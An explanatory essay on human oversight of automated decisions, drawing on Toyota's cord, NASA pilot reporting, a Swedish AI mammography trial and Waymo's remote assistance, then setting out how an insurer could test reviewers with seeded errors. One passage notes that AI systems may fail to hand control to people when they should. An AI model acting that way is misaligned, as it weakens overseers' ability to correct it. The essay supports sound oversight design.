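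How often people use such a cord depends on how they expect managers to react. Steve Schifferes reported for BBC News in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs twice a week, which Schifferes attributed to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Any difference in defects between the plants is unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap.

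Many oil companies give everyone on a rig the authority to stop unsafe work. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had this authority in April 2010, when they accepted a mistaken explanation for a failed pressure test on the well. The blowout that followed killed 11 people. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported that, in a survey by the rig's owner shortly before the blowout, 46 per cent of crew members thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Fear may have discouraged objections, but the crew also seem to have believed the explanation, and the authority to stop work is of little use when people don't recognise the danger.

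Confidential reporting removes a different penalty. Pilots were reluctant to tell the FAA about their own mistakes because it could punish them. Since 1976 they have been able to report them to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

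Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed more than two million of these reports. Many describe errors that somebody caught in time, so accident investigators would never see them. But because reporting is voluntary, the totals can't show how common any error is or how many accidents the system has prevented.

A report also helps only if someone acts on it. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, a captain used NASA's reporting system to call the 737 MAX flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The system protected the captain, but it could not make Boeing or the FAA act before the Ethiopian Airlines crash four months later.

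### How AI sorted mammograms in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally examine every mammogram. A trial with almost 106,000 women tested whether AI could show where the second reader was most useful. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which decided how many radiologists would read it.

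| AI's risk score | Readers | What the AI showed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One radiologist | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One radiologist | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two radiologists | The score and marks on suspicious areas |

Radiologists could see the score from the start but read each image before turning on the marks. For the roughly 1 per cent of examinations with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. They could also refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. If the software failed to analyse an examination, two radiologists read it in the usual way.

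*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) report the results.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
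| Cancers diagnosed later that screening had missed, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Total readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The difference in later diagnoses could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a 20 per cent increase, the limit the researchers had set.

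The sorting probably helped because it made cancer less rare in the examinations where radiologists looked hardest. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers detected by screening had a score of 10. If the same was true here, about 8 per cent of the 3,800 examinations with that score showed cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Hernström and colleagues told radiologists the scores so that they would be readier to suspect cancer in examinations that scored 10 and slower to suspect it in the others.

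Radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women the AI placed in the highest-risk 1 per cent, despite the instruction. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that took place. Unlike systems in which the machine decides the confident cases alone, this one also kept a person in every decision, so somebody could notice a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk.

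The trial can't separate the effect of sorting from that of the marks. It took place at a single reading centre, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists and one company's AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. It also didn't test how well the radiologists read without AI afterwards, which matters given the colonoscopy study of doctors who had grown used to AI.

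The trial gave radiologists better information and sent the second reader to the cases most likely to need one. It did not try to change radiologists' incentive to be careful. The hospital gained from the lower workload, but it could not save time by missing many more cancers, because the researchers had set a minimum detection rate for the trial to continue.

### Why Google gave up driver takeovers

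In 2012 Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on the motorway. They had promised to watch the road and knew that cameras were recording them, but one turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, by then called Waymo, said in 2017 that others had napped or put on make-up. Krafcik thought people in that state would struggle to take over because they no longer knew what was happening around the car. Google decided to build cars that would never need an urgent takeover.

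Waymo's cars have to brake and steer around hazards without human help. One that hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, had already braked to a stop by the time a remote agent became involved. The agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The pupil reported minor injuries.

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explains what happens when a car asks for advice:

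1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The system passes the request to an available agent with a certificate for that kind of question, which may be anything from whether the car is clean to how to get around an obstacle.
3. The agent usually answers within seconds. The car keeps driving or waiting in the meantime, and in most cases resolves the question before the answer arrives.
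4. The car uses or rejects the advice, and the agent moves on to a request from another car.

If the connection fails, a Waymo car can look for a safe place to pull over. Agents cannot drive the car remotely, except with a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had used this tool only in training.

Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. This result is for the whole system, so it is only weak evidence of how good the remote agents' advice is. Waymo keeps the number of requests secret, and that number would not measure how often the agents were right.

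### When the remote agent was wrong

The clearest public case of an agent giving a wrong answer involved a school bus in Austin in January 2026. Neither the lack of a US driving licence nor a slow connection that delayed the pictures is a likely explanation, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked about both. The agent worked in Michigan, and the half of Waymo's agents who hold only foreign licences work in the Philippines. The typical delay from an American centre is 0.15 seconds, but four other vehicles had time to pass the stopped bus before the agent replied.

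It is unclear whether agents contributed to other violations. The NTSB also lists a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route, but does not mention an agent's advice. By late January, Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen such citations in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. At least four came after a November 2025 software update that Waymo had intended to solve the problem. The later federal inquiry that Reuters reported covers 2,895 vehicles.

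Waymo's main protection against bad advice is the car's ability to reject it. This should work fairly well when an agent suggests a route, because the car can check whether something is in the way. It works less well when the car requests help identifying what its sensors detect, because a car that could reliably spot a wrong answer would not have needed help. Agents therefore have the most influence over these identifications.

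Waymo gives its agents reasons to be careful. It measures them on correctness as well as speed, whereas Cigna's scorecards reportedly tracked how quickly doctors cleared cases. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses their certificate until they have retrained. This also gives agents a reason to keep quiet when they realise too late that an answer was wrong, a problem that NASA's reporting system solves for pilots. Waymo reduces this risk by logging every answer and checking a sample.

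Waymo has removed the urgent takeover, but it still relies on its agents for situations the cars handle badly. In 2026 the company told NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, that its remedy for cars driving into motorway construction zones would include more remote assistance as well as better software. A surge in requests can still overwhelm the agents, as it did during the San Francisco power cut.

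### Which arrangements changed the operator's interests

| Arrangement | Effect on ability | Effect on the operator's interests |
|---|---|---|
| Threat image projection | More frequent threats and instant feedback | Scores can bring retraining, rewards or penalties |
| Driver-monitoring cameras | An alarm when attention fails | Little, unless an employer sees the results |
| Simulator practice | Maintains some skills | Little, beyond the need to pass checks |
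| Toyota's cord | Brings help | Makes stopping less likely to attract blame |
| Confidential reporting | Lets others learn from mistakes | Removes most penalties for honest mistakes |
| Swedish mammography trial | Better information and a second reader where cancer is likeliest | None intended |
| Waymo's remote assistance | No need to take over a moving car within seconds | Agents' results affect whether they can keep working |

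Improving ability alone worked best for people who already wanted to catch errors, such as the Swedish radiologists. Where people risked a penalty for speaking up, the employer or regulator also had to remove it.

These organisations had little to gain from the errors they wanted people to catch. Toyota has to repair the defects its workers miss, and a missed bomb would be a disaster for an airport. An insurer that profits from wrongful denials could adopt the same methods and still fail its patients, for example by seeding its reviewers' work only with claims that the software had wrongly approved. Reviewers would then learn to look for claims to deny, and they would score highly even if they never questioned a denial.

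## How to specify and test a handoff

Much recent advice on human oversight describes good oversight but not the order in which to build it or how to tell whether it works. A deployer can still assemble a procedure from this advice. A hypothetical insurer, for example, might have an AI that drafts 2,000 claim decisions a day and four reviewers who each have seven hours a day to check them.

### What the frameworks propose

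*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several disciplines, divides oversight into three layers. Reviewers correct individual outputs as they appear, developers watch for patterns over days or weeks and can redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. The deployer uses a template to record who monitors what in each layer and what they can do about a problem. The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave problems to the other.

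*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists measures for developers and deployers, including planted errors, enforced breaks and a rule that reviewers must not benefit from approving the AI's output. Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. They advise deployers to make access to logs a condition of adopting an AI agent, and to decide in advance who can halt it.

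For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marks on 82 student answers. Most began by marking every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. The participants then designed their own screens on paper. The researchers combined these ideas with a theory of job design into 12 considerations, such as giving reviewers varied work and a clear understanding of their role.

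All four agree that adding a person to the process is not enough and that the organisation has to make the job possible, but they disagree about how much work to demand on each case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the AI's. This requires reviewers to do much of the task that the workshop participants resented repeating. Two of the workshop groups removed the accept and reject buttons for individual answers. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment, so a deployer has more reason to use it occasionally, to maintain skills, than on every case.

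Most of this advice has not been tested as a whole. The trials of the template showed it helps people think through their arrangements, but did not measure whether it prevents harm. The workshops ended with designs on paper, so they can't show whether the designs would help reviewers catch more errors.

### State which errors reviewers must catch

An instruction to "check the AI's decisions" is too vague to test. The insurer could instead require reviewers to catch three kinds of error: denying a valid claim, paying an invalid one, and overlooking a document the claimant sent.

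The last kind, missing information, is easy to overlook. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Human reviewers may miss different things, but a test without omissions would not show whether they miss these too.

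Some failures are invisible in a single case. If the AI starts denying more claims from one region, each denial may look reasonable, so the insurer should assign an analyst to watch the totals.

The insurer should also set a pass mark before it sees any results. *Human review*, by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, advises this and asks organisations to document their sampling method, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. For example, the insurer might require reviewers to catch at least 75 per cent of the errors in the cases they review.

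### Give reviewers time, information and authority

The four reviewers together have 28 hours for checking each day. If they check all 2,000 drafts, they have about 50 seconds for each, but a proper check takes three minutes. Checking every draft properly would take 100 hours a day, or 15 reviewers.

With four reviewers, the insurer can afford 560 proper checks a day. It sends them the 500 cases in which the AI is least confident or an error would do the most harm, which takes 25 hours. The remaining three hours are enough for 60 more checks, which the insurer can divide between random cases from the other 1,500 and seeded errors. (Where the law requires a person to consider every denial, all the denials have to go to reviewers, and the insurer may need to hire more of them.)

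The random checks matter because the AI may be confident and wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the main American food-aid programme. When people reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors, even if the AI found every error it could detect. When people also reviewed other cases, 25 jurisdictions met the target with a weaker AI.

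This schedule leaves no slack. If one reviewer is ill, the others can check only 420 cases. Giving each reviewer an hour of training a week would take up the time needed for 80 checks. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) setting a maximum workload for each shift and having two people independently oversee decisions with legal effects. With the same staff, the insurer could then send on only 250 cases instead of 500.

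Reviewers need to see the claimant's documents and the relevant policy wording next to the AI's draft decision, with a link from each reason for a denial to the evidence behind it. Their job description should state that they can override the AI. They also need the authority to stop a whole category of decisions, for example if the AI is misreading the dates on hospital bills.

### Find out who gains when an error passes

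The next step is to list what the reviewers and the insurer gain or lose when a reviewer intervenes. Suppose an override takes five minutes longer than an approval because the reviewer has to write a new letter. A reviewer who makes 12 overrides a day will finish an hour behind a colleague who approves everything. If the insurer ranks reviewers by the number of cases they clear, it penalizes the one who finds errors.

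One workshop group's simple solution was to separate finding errors from fixing them. The insurer can have other staff write the new letters, so that overriding a draft takes a reviewer no longer than approving it. Mitchell and colleagues would also drop volume targets and reward careful oversight. The insurer could, for example, pay reviewers a bonus for correcting seeded errors, but it would also have to penalise needless overrides.

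The insurer's own interest is harder to change. Wrongly denying a £400 claim saves it £400 unless the claimant successfully challenges the decision. Paying reviewers better doesn't remove that gain. A regulator could remove it by using the random checks to estimate how many valid claims the insurer denies, then charging the insurer at least what it saved. The insurer could also commit to searching for similar cases and paying those claimants whenever a check finds a wrongful denial. Managers whose bonuses depend on lower claim payments should not set the reviewers' targets.

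### Train on real failures and choose a safe default

New reviewers should practise on errors that earlier reviewers missed, mixed with correct decisions so that they don't learn to reject everything. The EDPS recommends exercises based on known failures, and periodic tests of how well people decide without the system. The insurer could have each reviewer decide a few claims a week without seeing the AI's draft.

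The insurer also needs a rule for cases that nobody checks in time. If the AI's denial takes effect automatically, the insurer saves money by employing too few reviewers. A safer rule is to pay small claims, hold larger ones for a reviewer, and require an interim payment if the review misses a deadline. The insurer will pay some invalid claims this way, but it will also bear the cost of its own delays.

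This rule should apply whether or not the AI requests help. Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary of an earlier EDPS report, notes that most systems can't accurately assess their own limits and may not hand over control when they should. The insurer could therefore hold all denials of a certain type if their number suddenly doubles, regardless of the AI's confidence.

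### Measure what the reviewers catch

A deployer could complete every step so far and still have reviewers who miss most errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments. Checklists are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, while experiments can show this but require money and expertise. They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. A claims office can run a simple test as part of its daily work.

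Of the 60 spare checks a day, the insurer uses 50 for random cases and 10 for seeded errors. To make a seeded error, a specialist takes a claim with a known correct outcome and alters the AI's draft. The software blocks the altered decision from reaching the claimant. After ten working days, reviewers have seen 100 seeded errors and corrected 80, a catch rate of 80 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is

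1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.078,

or about 8 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent, so the insurer can't yet be confident that its reviewers meet the 75 per cent standard. About 250 seeded errors would reduce the margin to 5 points. Each reviewer has seen only about 25, which gives a margin of 16 points for an individual score, far too wide for deciding anyone's pay.

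An error should count as caught only if the final decision is right. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs. But they revised only 21 per cent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, and 17 per cent where it was right.

The table shows invented results for the insurer's first ten days.

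| Measure | How the insurer gets it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 100 seeded errors | 80 corrected |
| Errors in cases not sent to reviewers | 500 random checks | 5 errors found |
| Wrong overrides | A specialist rechecks 100 of the 490 overrides in referred cases, without seeing either earlier decision | 18 were mistakes |
| Response time | Time spent on each case, and how long claimants wait | 3 minutes a case in the morning, 2 in the last hour |
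| Treatment of people who objected | Interviews, ratings, shifts and contract renewals | One reviewer lost a preferred shift after stopping a category of denials |

If 18 per cent of the 490 overrides were mistakes, reviewers corrected about 400 errors in the referred cases and introduced about 90. At a catch rate of 80 per cent, the 5,000 referred cases must have contained about 500 errors, or 50 a day. At the same rate, finding 5 errors in 500 random cases suggests that about 6 were present, which implies roughly 19 errors a day among the 1,500 cases not sent to reviewers.

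The AI therefore makes about 69 errors a day, of which reviewers correct about 40. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors they see, but just under 60 per cent of all the AI's errors. They also add about 9 errors a day, so 37 or 38 wrong decisions still go out, a little over half the number the AI would produce alone. The estimate for the unreferred cases is rough, because 5 errors in 500 is consistent with a true total of about 6 to 44 a day.

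The insurer should report serious errors separately, since wrongly denying urgent surgery matters more than underpaying a claim by £20. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI companies, covering the defects in a random sample of AI-generated work, how severe they are and how long it takes to discover them.

Faster checks in the last hour may mean that reviewers are tired or that they are getting easier cases. Mitchell and colleagues treat shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate as a possible sign of fading attention. The reviewer who lost a shift may have lost it for an unrelated reason. Four reviewers are too few to settle this statistically, so somebody outside the claims department should investigate. If colleagues believe that losing the shift was a punishment, they may stop objecting, whatever the manager intended.

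### Withdraw the automation if the test fails

If reviewers fall short of the standard, the insurer should first find out why. More time may help if they rushed, and a better display may help if they never saw the missing document. The insurer should retest after any such change. It should also retest after a major update to the AI, because reviewers may still be looking for the old version's errors. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often deployers should repeat these tests.

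Meanwhile, the AI should not continue issuing the decisions that failed the test. The ICO suggests a manual fallback and an agreed period for developers to fix the problem. A manual fallback is difficult for a company that has already cut its staff. If deciding a claim from scratch takes ten minutes, the four reviewers can decide 168 a day, and the insurer would need 48 people to decide all 2,000.

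A partial withdrawal is more realistic. The AI could keep approving straightforward claims while people take over the denials, or the insurer could switch it off only for the type of claim it handles badly. The insurer would need to arrange temporary staff before it starts using the AI, and practise the change at least once. According to the EDPS, a system that frequently needs people to intervene to avoid harm should not go into production until its designers have fixed it, so adding reviewers is not always the right solution.

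### Whether oversight costs too much

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that real oversight takes the time and expertise that AI was supposed to free. This objection is serious when the reviewer has to repeat the AI's analysis to check it, but weaker when checking is quicker than doing the work. At the insurer, deciding 2,000 claims a day from scratch would take 333 hours, while properly checking 2,000 drafts would take 100. The insurer could review every case and still save 70 per cent of the labour, though that is much less than it saves with four reviewers.

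The choice of AI also affects how much human review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. At the insurer, that difference would be 192 cases a day, or almost ten hours of checking. A buyer should therefore compare how much review each system needs as well as how accurate it is.

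### Whether reviewers will game the test

The insurer can change who writes the seeded errors so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them. It can check whether this works by having a specialist recheck cases the reviewers approved. If the 80 per cent catch rate applies to real errors too, about 2 per cent of the approved referred cases should be wrong, or 4 in a sample of 200. If the specialist finds 20, the reviewers are probably recognising the seeded errors, or those errors are easier to find than real ones.

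Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data for other purposes. They suggest responding to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or retraining. This gives reviewers less reason to game the test than a penalty would, but it also does less to motivate a reviewer who doesn't want to check. The insurer could start with group results and add individual rewards only after each reviewer has seen enough planted errors for a reliable score.

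### Who should run the test

A deployer that profits from errors may not want to measure them, and even a well-meaning one may misjudge its own oversight. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the regulator examined believed people were meaningfully involved in their automated recruitment, but the evidence indicated that the software was in practice making the decisions alone.

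Hiring an outside auditor doesn't solve this if the auditor depends on the deployer for work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the existing system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

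The experiment covered 473 plants, 233 of which moved to a new auditing system. According to 3ie, which publishes impact evaluations, the researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, while independent agencies rechecked some of the reports. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and that the plants then reduced their pollution.

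A regulator could do the same for insurers by collecting a levy, assigning auditors at random and having a second team recheck some of their work. The auditors would choose the seeded errors, keep them secret from the claims department, and report to the regulator as well as the insurer. The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which are essential. Auditing claims is also harder than measuring smoke, because competent specialists may disagree about whether a treatment was necessary. The regulator could begin with errors that are hard to dispute, such as denials made without considering a document already in the file.
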